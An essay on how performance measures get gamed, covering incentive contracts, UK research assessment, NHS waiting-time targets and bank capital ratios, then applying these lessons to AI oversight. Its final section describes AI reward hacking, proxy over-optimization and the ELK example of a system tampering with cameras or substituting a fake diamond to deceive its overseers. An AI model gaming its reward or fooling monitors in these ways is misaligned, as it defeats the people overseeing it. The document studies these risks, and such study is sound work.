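An employee cannot sue over an opinion. A firm that promises a bonus for good work can therefore call the work poor and keep the money. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, ask when employees can trust such a promise. In their model, what restrains the firm is that employees who have been cheated once will never believe it again. The firm pays a bonus b only if the profit it expects from keeping its employees' trust is worth at least as much as the bonus:

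V(b)/r ≥ b

Here V(b) is the expected yearly profit when employees trust the promise, and r is the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future profit.

Suppose a good result is worth $10,000 to the firm, and an employee's effort makes one more likely. The ideal bonus is the full $10,000, because the employee then weighs effort against its full value to the firm. The firm makes its profit by paying a lower salary. The table rescales an example from Baker and colleagues, in which the firm earns about $633 a year under this bonus.

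| Discount rate | Value of future profit under the full bonus | Largest bonus employees can trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12,667 | $10,000 |
| 7% | $9,048 | about $8,900 |
| 10% | $6,333 | none |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, the firm would rather keep $10,000 than preserve its reputation, but it will honor a slightly smaller promise. At 10 percent, it will break any promise. The risk that the relationship will end also raises the effective discount rate. A firm that discounts at 5 percent and sees a 5 percent chance each year of parting from its employees behaves as if its rate were about 10.5 percent, so its promises are worthless even though it is as patient as the firm in the first row.

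An accurate objective measure can make this problem worse. If the firm could do nearly as well by paying on a formula alone, it loses little by breaking its promise, so employees have less reason to trust it. But a formula too crude to be profitable by itself can help, because it makes an honest relationship more valuable without giving the firm a good alternative. In one of the examples with a discount rate of 9 percent, neither a formula nor a discretionary bonus works alone, but the two work together.

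Baker and colleagues illustrate this with Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from a fixed rate per item and half from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, ideas and cooperation. At IBM, prospects worsened around 1990, employees stopped trusting the firm's promise of lifetime employment, and the firm moved toward measured results for each business unit. Both cases fit the model, but Baker and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and other explanations are possible.

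Judgment can also correct a number without replacing it. A supervisor who knows that one worker had easy jobs and another had hard ones can weigh the same output differently. Baker and colleagues describe a composite case, taken from a consultant to professional firms, in which a law firm's pay committee looked at billable hours and fees collected but refused to publish weights because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula.

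### Why rational supervisors may not distinguish much

Baker and colleagues mostly assume that the firm and the employee both see how good the work was, so the employee knows when the firm has cheated. Often only the supervisor has an opinion, and an employee can't tell an honest bad rating from an excuse to save money. Macleod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, extended the standard economic model to such evaluations and found that under the best contract, pay varies less with performance than it would if a court could verify performance.

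The firm must gain nothing from giving a bad rating. Lang (2023) explains that earlier research showed contracts fail to motivate employees in this setting unless some money can go to a third party. The firm has to spend the same total whatever rating it reports, so any money it withholds from the employee must leave the firm, perhaps as a gift to charity. Economists call this money burning. Because it is wasteful, the contract should burn as little as possible.

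Suppose an employee's effort costs him the equivalent of $3,000 and affects his rating like this:

| Rating | Chance if he works hard | Chance if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 20% |
| Fair | 30% | 40% |
| Poor | 10% | 40% |

A $10,000 penalty for a poor rating is just enough to make a worker work hard, because slacking raises the chance of a poor rating by 30 percentage points. Hard workers still get a poor rating 10 percent of the time, so the firm wastes $1,000 on average. If the firm applies the same penalty to fair and poor ratings, $7,500 is enough, but hard workers now pay it 40 percent of the time and the average waste rises to $3,000. The scheme that wastes the least therefore pays everyone the same except those with the worst rating, so a supervisor who treats good and fair work alike is not necessarily lazy or timid.

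This extreme version depends on special assumptions. Qian (2014), in *Three Essays on Subjective Performance Evaluation*, shows that it holds if the employee's dread of losing all income has no limit, or if the aim is to minimize waste. A firm that cares about its own budget may prefer the broader penalty in the example, since it sets aside $7,500 instead of $10,000. Under Qian's more general assumptions, the best contract may raise pay gradually with performance, or pay nothing below some threshold and the full amount above it.

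Burning money is also unrealistic for most organizations, as Qian points out. A fixed bonus pool avoids it, because whatever one employee loses goes to another. *Delegating performance evaluation* (2020) supports this design for another reason. If a firm leaves ratings to a reviewer who may be too lenient, its best policy is to fix the set of prizes in advance and let the reviewer decide only who gets which. Some employees then receive a small prize even when everyone did well. A pool can also reward people for undermining their colleagues, and Qian finds that the firm may be unable to prevent this.

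A biased judge also does damage that is hard to detect. Macleod finds that discrimination against an employee lowers both pay and performance. A study that compares people with equal performance will therefore underestimate the discrimination, because part of its effect is lower performance.

### Professional norms

These models treat the employee as someone who works only for pay. Defenders of the professions assume instead that shared norms, long training and accountability to peers do much of what incentives are meant to do. Surgeons and historians learn a common standard of good work in training, and most of them want to meet it. Colleagues can also ask for reasons. A surgeon who chose a risky operation can explain the choice to other surgeons, who can usually tell a sound reason from an excuse, whereas a mortality rate records only the death. Armies that state the purpose of an order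 and leave the method to subordinates rely on judgment in a similar way, as do regulators that write broad principles instead of detailed rules.

Baker and colleagues observe that if one senior professor evaluated a candidate for a permanent university post, the candidate could concentrate on whatever that professor liked. This is much harder with a committee whose members have different biases, and harder still if the evaluators' names are confidential.

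The professional view requires outsiders to trust a group that judges its own members. Peers may share an interest in protecting one another or in rewarding fashionable work, and people without the training have trouble checking their judgments.

### How the Research Excellence Framework works

British research assessment offers an unusually well-documented comparison of peer review and metrics. The United Kingdom has judged its universities' research mainly by peer review since 1986, through what is now called the Research Excellence Framework (REF). For the 2014 round, universities submitted 190,962 publications in 36 fields. Expert panels rated each from one star, for nationally recognized work, to four stars, for "world-leading" work. These ratings made up 65 percent of a university's assessment, and the panels based the rest on case studies of the research's effect on society and on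 evidence about the research environment.

In 2017–18 the English funding council distributed about £685 million based on publication ratings, or roughly £10,000 a year for each four-star publication and £2,000 for each three-star one. The 2014 assessment exercise cost an estimated £246 million, of which universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions. Citation counts seem a much cheaper way to divide the money.

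The funding council published an independent review of that idea, *The Metric Tide*, in 2015. After 15 months of consultation and analysis, Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues (2015) concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement". They called peer review the "least worst" form of academic governance and gave several reasons to keep it. They found that metrics gave significantly different results from the panels for individual publications. Most metrics agreed less well with the panels on recent work, databases covered the arts and humanities poorly, and in a few fields the agreement differed for women and early-career researchers. They also expected citation targets to encourage gaming, and doubted that extra metrics would save money unless peer review was cut back.

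The Metric Tide accepts the use of metrics, but its principles for "responsible metrics" call for good data that the people being evaluated can check, a range of indicators suited to each field, and regular updates as people respond. Most of those who gave evidence to the review were skeptical of a larger role for metrics. Their skepticism matters for whether academics would accept a new system, but it is weak evidence about how accurate metrics are, since many of them had a stake in the answer.

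### Whether citations agree with the panels

*Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) challenges the statistical part of that conclusion. *The Metric Tide* reported correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 between metrics and panel ratings for single publications. But the REF assesses universities, and errors on single publications can cancel out when the results are combined. If those errors were independent, the error in an average over 100 publications would typically be a tenth as large as the error on one.

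Traag and Waltman therefore compared the share of each university's publications in a field that earned four stars with the share that ranked among the 10 percent most cited in their field and year. The correlation between these shares exceeded 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health. They also compared totals, but consider those correlations uninformative because a large university will have many four-star and many highly cited papers whatever their average quality. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for totals but only 0.39 for shares.

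Even when the correlation is high, the differences can matter to a university. In the fields with the best agreement, a switch to citations would typically change a university's share of four-star work by about 3 percentage points and its funding by about 15 percent. Some changes would be far larger. Oxford's physicists would have 22 percent fewer four-star publications, and Aberystwyth's would have 255 percent more.

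A second panel might also have disagreed with the first, but nobody had measured by how much, so Traag and Waltman simulated it. In their model, changing only the reviewers would move a typical university's funding by 10 to 15 percent in many fields. Using citations instead of peer review moved it by 12 percent in physics, so citations did about as well there as another panel might have. This comparison depends on the level of disagreement they assumed. Some panels had also seen citation data, and other reviewers may have looked it up, which would make the two methods agree more. Without an independent standard of quality, a gap between the methods does not show which one is wrong.

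Even so, Traag and Waltman do not recommend replacing the panels. Their figures describe citations when panels still decided funding. If the funding formula used citations directly, researchers would have a much stronger reason to chase them, and the agreement between citations and panel judgments could weaken in the way Goodhart described. The results undermine the claim that citations are too inaccurate to use in any field, but they can't show whether citations would stay accurate if funding depended on them.

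### What the judges must be like

Judges must be competent, which requires time and information as well as training. In the law firm, the founding partners knew everyone's work and could persuade colleagues that their pay decisions were reasoned. After the firm had grown, partners complained that the committee knew too little to judge them and asked for objective criteria. In the REF, time was scarce. The panelists' time cost £19 million, at most about £100 for each publication, and they also had other evidence to assess.

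Judges must also be independent of one another and of the people they judge. A committee whose members all favor the same kind of research offers little more protection than one judge, and a reviewer who only follows citation counts adds no information beyond those counts. Pay can compromise independence too. In a model of teams whose members evaluate one another, Deb, Li and Mukherjee find that a worker's report on a colleague should not affect the worker's own pay, because otherwise the reports are hard to keep truthful.

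Finally, judges must be willing to give bad news. A supervisor usually hands out the company's money and has to face the employee afterward, which can encourage generous ratings, whereas Baker and colleagues worry about a firm that underrates its staff to save money. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, show that ratings drift upward even when a manager wants to be accurate, provided the manager is uncertain about performance and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. Expert panels may also be too generous. Traag and Waltman cite a study that found the REF's reviewers less strict about awarding four stars in 2014 than their predecessors were in 2008.

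## The case for keeping a few hard numbers

Some critics argue that all three kinds of safeguard do more harm than the gaming they prevent. They would instead publish a few simple numbers, attach consequences to them, and accept some gaming. The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology.

### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between predictions made by clinicians and by formulas. Each used information about a person, such as test scores or past offenses, to predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in nearly all the comparisons. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and clinicians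 did substantially better in only a small minority of studies.

The formulas can be simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes studied weighted sums whose weights had not been optimized for prediction. Equal weights worked well, and even random weights tended to beat human judges if each had the right sign, so that, for example, better grades counted in a student's favor.

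Suppose a university predicts its students' results from two unrelated measures, school grades (correlation with later results 0.5) and an essay (0.3). The prediction's correlation with the results is 0.58 with the best possible weights and 0.57 with equal weights. It is only 0.41 for an admissions officer who knows the best weights but whose mood adds as much variation to the ratings as the evidence does. A formula does better here mainly because it treats the same evidence the same way every time.

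Dawes emphasized that experts still have to decide what to measure. Meehl also allowed for rare facts that a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week, but he has just broken his leg, the clinician should overrule it.

These studies mostly concern outcomes that do not react to the formula. A tumor looks the same however it will be scored, but a prisoner who learns that attending classes counts toward parole may attend them for that reason alone. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives an extreme example. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An official inquiry recommended a way of monitoring deaths that, applied to past records, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his patients'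 deaths below it, while innocent doctors would have come under suspicion.

The research on prediction therefore can't show that a formula withstands gaming, but it weakens the claim that experts combine evidence better than a simple rule, at least when both have the same evidence.

### English hospital targets

The best-documented test of crude, high-stakes targets comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), where patients had long faced waits of more than a year for planned treatment. From 2001 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, a local organization that runs hospitals or ambulances. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, with a small set, including waiting times, designated as key. Managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror".

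Reported performance improved quickly, and evidence of gaming followed.

| Target | Reported result | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed 40 percent in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70 percent in 2002–03 | A third of trusts "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
| Emergency patients leave the department within 4 hours | The share staying longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they could meet the target |
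| No patient waits more than 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts |

Some of the gaming harmed patients. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Other tricks only changed labels. Hospitals had to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

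Patients' reports also cast doubt on the official figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests real improvement as well as exaggeration.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported gain was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data. They did not recommend abandoning the targets. Besides the unpredictable checks they had proposed in 2004, they wanted regular audits and visits by inspectors who could talk to staff.

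### Whether the waiting really fell

Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English system of sanctions. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits for planned treatment changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004. It took waiting times from the records of treated patients, not from the waiting-list returns that the government used to judge managers. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. The longest waits fell most, and the 90th percentile (the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded) fell by 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) made a similar comparison between England and Wales, and Propper and colleagues report that an early version also found that targets shortened waits.

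Propper and colleagues then looked for the harm that critics had predicted. They found no fall in emergency admissions and no evidence that hospitals sent patients home sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, for patients overall and for those with heart attacks. Waits for the patients whom hospitals treated fastest rose by about a day, which is a small harm.

Propper and colleagues did find signs of list manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients they considered unfit or unavailable for surgery, and time spent suspended did not count toward the target. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit was one percentage point higher, hospitals suspended about 2 percent more patients and removed nearly 3 percent more from the list. Propper and colleagues suspect that this was mostly better list management or too small to matter. But their quality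 measures cover only treated patients, so they could miss harm to someone who never received an operation.

Weak targets did not guarantee honest figures either. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) found that Scotland left some patients out of its published waiting figures, including those who had turned down an admission date. In December 2002 these exclusions covered 28 percent of people waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody waiting more than 12 months, but Scotland would have missed the 12-month target under the English counting rules.

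The English policy combined published results, threats to managers' jobs and extra money, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the numbers. But Propper and colleagues found that the gains remained after they adjusted for spending and staffing. They also suggest that the targets worked partly because nearly everyone agreed that long waits were a problem, which may have given staff a shared mission.

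### Deaths and the four-hour target

The emergency target is a harder test, because doctors who hurry may make worse decisions. From 2004 English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours, and in 2010 the government lowered the standard to 95 percent. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the standard in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140.

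Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the effect of a four-hour target on 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. More than a tenth of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark. The researchers had no reliable waiting data from before the target, so they fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from that mark and used it to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened the stays of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours.

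To measure the target's effect on deaths, Gruber and colleagues had to account for a change in the mix of patients. The target moves some patients who would have stayed longer into the group that leaves before four hours. Patients who stay longer tend to have more serious conditions, so this change alone would alter the group's death rate. The researchers calculated the rate that the new mix would produce if the target had no other effect, then compared it with the actual rate. Among affected patients, deaths within 30 days were 14 percent lower than predicted.

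The calculation assumes that the patients whom doctors sped up were typical of those who would have waited just as long. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing characteristics that a hospital cannot change, such as age, and found little difference. Staff could also have produced the spike by recording false times, but a check of the final digits of the recorded waits suggested that they had miscoded under 1 percent of records.

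*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, estimates that the target lowered an affected patient's chance of dying within a year from 9 percent to 8.7 percent, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The target also increased hospital admissions by about 12 percent. Many of the extra patients needed little treatment, and hospitals probably admitted them only to meet the four-hour limit. This raised the average cost per affected patient by £95, or 5 percent, but the cost for each year of healthy life gained was within the range the NHS normally accepts.

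If the estimate is right, the target saved lives even though it distorted medical decisions. Deaths probably fell because speed matters for conditions such as stroke and sepsis, where the fall was greatest. Patient groups whose waits fell more also had larger falls in mortality, while groups with more extra admissions did not. The researchers acknowledge on VoxEU, an economics website, that this comparison does not prove causation.

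Other evidence is mixed. According to Open Forum, an Australian website, a study of 16 Australian hospitals found that a four-hour rule reduced overcrowding but could not establish whether it reduced deaths within 30 days. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarizes an observational study of more than five million patients in England, which linked waits of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients. This suggests that long waits are dangerous, although the sickest patients may also be the hardest to place in a ward.

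The gains from a good target do not excuse the harm from a badly designed one. An average death rate does not measure the loss of sight in 25 patients, and a simple rule that follow-up appointments also count might have prevented it. Overall, the hospital evidence still favors the targets over the looser arrangements they replaced, but it does not show whether the same targets with proper audits would have done even better.

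### A simple rule for banks

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and lenders do, so regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount. The simplest measure is the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets. International rules came to rely instead on a ratio that gives each type of asset a weight for its risk, and large banks could use their own models to estimate many of the weights:

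leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the amount the bank holds of the first type of asset and w₁ is its weight.

Andrew Haldane, then a senior Bank of England official, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros attacked the complicated version in a 2012 speech, "The Dog and the Frisbee". The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by following a simple rule about where to look. They compared large banks that failed in the 2007–09 financial crisis with those that survived. The leverage ratio before the crisis helped tell the two groups apart, but the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably.

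Part of their explanation resembles Dawes's result. Bank failures are rare, so a regulator has little data from which to estimate thousands of weights, and a model that fits past losses closely may be fitting noise. They also argued that complicated rules give banks more places to look for loopholes.

The reply is that a simple ratio has loopholes too. Take a bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of mortgages.

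| Bank's situation | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages with a weight of 50 percent | 4% | 8% |
| Same mortgages, but the bank's model cuts the weight to 25 percent | 4% | 16% |
| Bank swaps the mortgages for riskier business loans with a weight of 100 percent | 4% | 4% |

The bank in the second row looks twice as safe on the risk-weighted ratio, although only its model has changed. The bank in the third row has become riskier, but its leverage ratio has not moved. A regulator that enforced only a leverage limit would encourage banks to swap safer assets for riskier loans, which usually pay more. Banks can also lower their reported leverage by moving assets off their books. Lehman Brothers did this before it failed in 2008 by treating some short-term borrowing as sales of securities around its reporting dates.

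The speech's evidence shares the weakness of the clinical studies. The leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because it was not yet a target. Before the crisis, many countries had no leverage limit, so many banks had little reason to manage that ratio, but they all had reason to manage the risk-weighted one. The later international rules, known as Basel III, use the leverage ratio as a backstop to the risk-weighted ratio, and researchers have tested combinations of bank ratios.

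### Thresholds instead of maximization

Evaluators can also keep a published formula and design it on the assumption that people will respond to it. They can limit maximization by paying only for clearing a threshold. In the teacher example, the teacher spent all ten hours on the tests when the bonus was 10 per tested hour. Suppose the school instead pays a lump sum for reaching six tested hours. The teacher would choose five without a bonus, and moving to six lowers the teacher's satisfaction by 1 unit, so any lump sum above 1 is enough. A lump sum of 100 has the same effect, because a seventh hour earns nothing more. High stakes therefore do much less damage under this rule, provided the school sets the threshold sensibly.

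Thresholds cause distortions of their own because they put strong pressure on those just short of the line and let those beyond it relax. Bevan and Hood note that English ambulance trusts aimed for their 75 percent target but did not try to exceed it. Some allegedly moved depots from rural areas to towns, which would have left rural patients with longer waits.

An evaluator might raise the target each year for anyone who meets it. Bevan and Hood report that when Soviet planners did this, factory managers learned to beat the plan only slightly, since a large success would bring a harder target the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

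The English waiting-list targets avoided much of this problem. In 2000 the government announced that the maximum wait would fall in steps from 18 months to six by the end of 2005, so a hospital that did well one year did not face a tougher target the next as a result. Propper and colleagues found no crowding of patients just below the maximum wait, perhaps because a patient who had waited just under the current limit would soon exceed the next one. Waits did pile up just below the four-hour limit, which never moved.

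### Scoring that allows for manipulation

Evaluators can also allow for manipulation when they choose the weights. Suppose a lender scores applicants partly on how many text messages they send, and each message adds w points. If sending m extra messages is as burdensome to an applicant as losing cm²/2 points, the applicant gains most by sending w/c extra messages, which raises the score by w²/c.

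If c were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score, much as the lender in the earlier example raised its bar from 50 to 60. The problem is that c differs between applicants. With a weight of 2, an applicant with c = 0.5 gains 8 points and one with c = 2 gains only 2, so manipulation opens a 6-point gap unrelated to repaying loans. Halving the weight cuts this gap to 1.5, a quarter of its size, but cuts the useful information in the score only by half. A lender should therefore put less weight on behavior that some people can fake easily, even if it predicts repayment well in past data.

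Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this approach in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Volunteers installed a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change particular habits, such as how many calls or texts they made, to learn how hard each habit was to change. They then offered rewards to people whom a scoring rule placed in a given category, using either an ordinary rule or one that accounted for this difficulty. When participants knew how the rules worked, the rule that accounted for difficulty classified them more accurately.

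This is direct evidence that a published formula can resist some manipulation without secrecy or human judges. But the lender needs to know what each trick costs, and the experiment measured those costs over a short period with modest rewards. A lender that used such a rule for years would have to keep measuring them, because a service that sent fake messages for a small fee would make its estimates obsolete.

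## Arguments for and against carrying these safeguards over to powerful AI

Some researchers expect a powerful AI system to become too capable for any set of measures or judges to keep in check, because it could search through far more ways to raise its score than its evaluators can follow, and they can't assume it shares their aims. The opposing argument is that people have much more control over an AI system than any manager has over staff.

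### Why better measures might stop working

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bases *What failure looks like* (2019) on the difference between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects easily measured goals to gain a larger advantage over hard-to-measure ones.

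Christiano accepts that people will be able to repair their proxies for a while. Suppose a city judges an automated police system by reported crime. If the system learns to discourage complaints, the city can add a survey of how safe residents feel. If it then learns to hide news of crime, the survey results will improve and the city will need another measure. Christiano expects such repairs to become too complex for human reasoning, so that people hand them over to automated trial and error. But trial and error also needs a measurable target, so it has the same problem.

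Christiano describes a scenario and does not estimate how fast oversight would fall behind. The people repairing the proxies would also have better tools. He argues that automated overseers would come under the same pressures as the systems they watch, but this matters most if people can't check the overseers, which is close to the conclusion he is arguing for.

### An omitted goal and a fixed budget

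In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized a similar worry as a theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the system's reward. All the attributes compete for limited resources.

Suppose the owner of a video feed cares about advertising revenue and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the levels of the two can add up to at most 6. Each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before. The first unit above zero is worth 8 and the next 4, while the first unit below zero reduces the total value by 16 and the next by 32. The feed's ranking system earns reward only for revenue.

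| Revenue level | Well-being level | Value of revenue (the system's reward) | Value of well-being | Total for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| 5 | 1 | 15.5 | 8 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 15.75 | 0 | 15.75 |
| 8 | −2 | 15.94 | −48 | −32.06 |

The total rises at first because the feed had given revenue too little weight. After that, each small gain in revenue reduces well-being by more and more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. The owner loses a third of the starting value if well-being can't fall below zero, and the total can fall without limit if well-being can.

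In one model, a content feed has four attributes (revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being), and the reward can include any two. Whichever two the designer picks, the owner eventually ends up worse off than at the start. Adding an indicator protects the attribute it covers but shifts the pressure to those still left out, so in this model only a complete list is safe.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: the reward never changes, the system pushes it as high as it will go, and at least one attribute left out of the reward can fall far enough to do serious harm. It also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, but some real goals improve together. For example, a program that runs faster may also be easier to maintain.

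Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the setup can fix the problem. In the first, the system leaves the omitted attributes as they were, so a higher reward means a real gain, although it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the owner regularly reviews the results and changes the reward. In the table, the owner would reward revenue until both levels reach 3 and then stop the system. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react, and if the owner can still change the reward and sees the true level of well-being at each review.

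### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimize

Under the stricter test in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy is unhackable if a rise in its expected value can never come with a fall in the expected value of the true goal.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If only the attic earns reward, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the attic and the bedroom both earn reward, this proxy reward never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it ignores the kitchen.

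The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days, it is worth 1.5 a day to the owner and gets a proxy reward of 0.5. If it cleans only the attic, it is worth 1 and gets a reward of 1, so the proxy rewards the worse behavior more. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible behavior exactly as the true goal does. A composite of many indicators would have to meet the same standard.

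Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although training would be unlikely to discover that behavior. If the system has only a finite set of behaviors, useful unhackable proxies always exist. A hackable proxy may also cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues optimized hand-built proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

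*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which optimization counts as reward hacking only when the true result is worse than that of some baseline behavior, such as typical human driving. In the video feed, moving from levels of 3 and 3 to levels of 5 and 1 shows that revenue is hackable in the strict sense. In the looser sense, with the first row as the baseline, hacking begins only when the total drops below 23.5. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable in this looser sense. This only rules out doing worse than the baseline, but many overseers would accept that.

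### More cameras on the vault

Regular reviews help only if the reviewer can see what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies what happens when the reviewer cannot. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show, and another searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. The search might find a way to stop thieves, but it might also find a way to tamper with the cameras or replace the diamond with a fake, and the footage would look the same.

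Adding cameras can make up for a wider search over plans, but only if the cameras fail independently. If they do, and each has an even chance of exposing a given bad plan, 20 cameras miss about one bad plan in a million and 30 miss about one in a billion, so ten more cameras make up for a thousandfold increase in the number of plans searched. But a good fake diamond fools all the cameras at once, as does a change to the recording system they share. Extra cameras don't help against such a plan, and a wider search is more likely to find one.

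Training the model to answer the question "Is the diamond safe?" runs into a similar problem. People can supply correct answers only for cases they can check. In those cases, a model that reports what is really there gives the same answers as one that reports what a human viewer would believe. The two models differ only when the footage deceives the viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider several richer sets of training data and argue that none removes the difficulty. An expert panel that watched the same footage would be just as easy to fool.

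The Alignment Research Center's arguments deliberately assume the worst case, in which the system has a way to fool any set of sensors. Its announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) states that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* offers cases meant to show that additional sensors or experiments, perhaps designed with AI help, could fail to expose tampering. A counterexample proves that a method has no guarantee, but not how often the method would fail. If locking the door is easier than deceiving 30 cameras, the search for a strategy may well find locking the door first.

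### What overseers can do that managers cannot

The overseer of an AI system can run it on the same task a thousand times and change one detail, or test thousands of copies at once, whereas a manager who suspects a car mechanic of inventing repairs can't repeat a past job with a different customer. If a system cheats on 1 percent of runs, there is about a 95 percent chance that it will cheat at least once in 300 runs.

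Overseers can also limit how far optimization goes. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. An overseer with a held-out measure, one that does not feed into the reward, can stop training before the collapse. A school has less control over a teacher, because it can weaken a bonus but can't limit how hard the teacher thinks about it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the possible behaviors or control optimization, and they advise validating a system trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

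It may even be possible to extract what a system has worked out. If the vault model predicts the footage correctly, it may contain information about tampering that the footage hides. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes research that aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the footage will falsely show it there. The center presents this as work in progress, but employers have no comparable way to find out what their employees know.

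All of these tools except the last depend on someone recognizing a bad result. Repeating a test a thousand times does not help if a fake diamond looks real on video every time. Thousands of copies of one model share its flaws, so their judgments are not independent. Testing works best against failures that leave visible traces, such as code that deletes files, and when the system cannot tell a test from real use.

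### Several measures and the people affected

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that AI makes gaming worse because training a model means optimizing a measure. They would still keep metrics, but recommend using several without combining them into a single score. They also recommend collecting qualitative accounts, such as interviews with users, and involving a range of people, including those the system affects most.

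One of their cases supports human accounts better than a slate of metrics. At least 22 American states used essay-grading software that scored mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. One trick gamed several indicators at once, though anyone who read the essays would have noticed. The people affected can also supply information that no official measure contains, as when patients' survey answers cast doubt on the English hospitals' waiting figures.

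Outside audits could add another check, but auditors may miss the same problems as the developer. *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, an article on hiring algorithms, observes that audits often cover only a narrow range of concerns that the developer set in advance.

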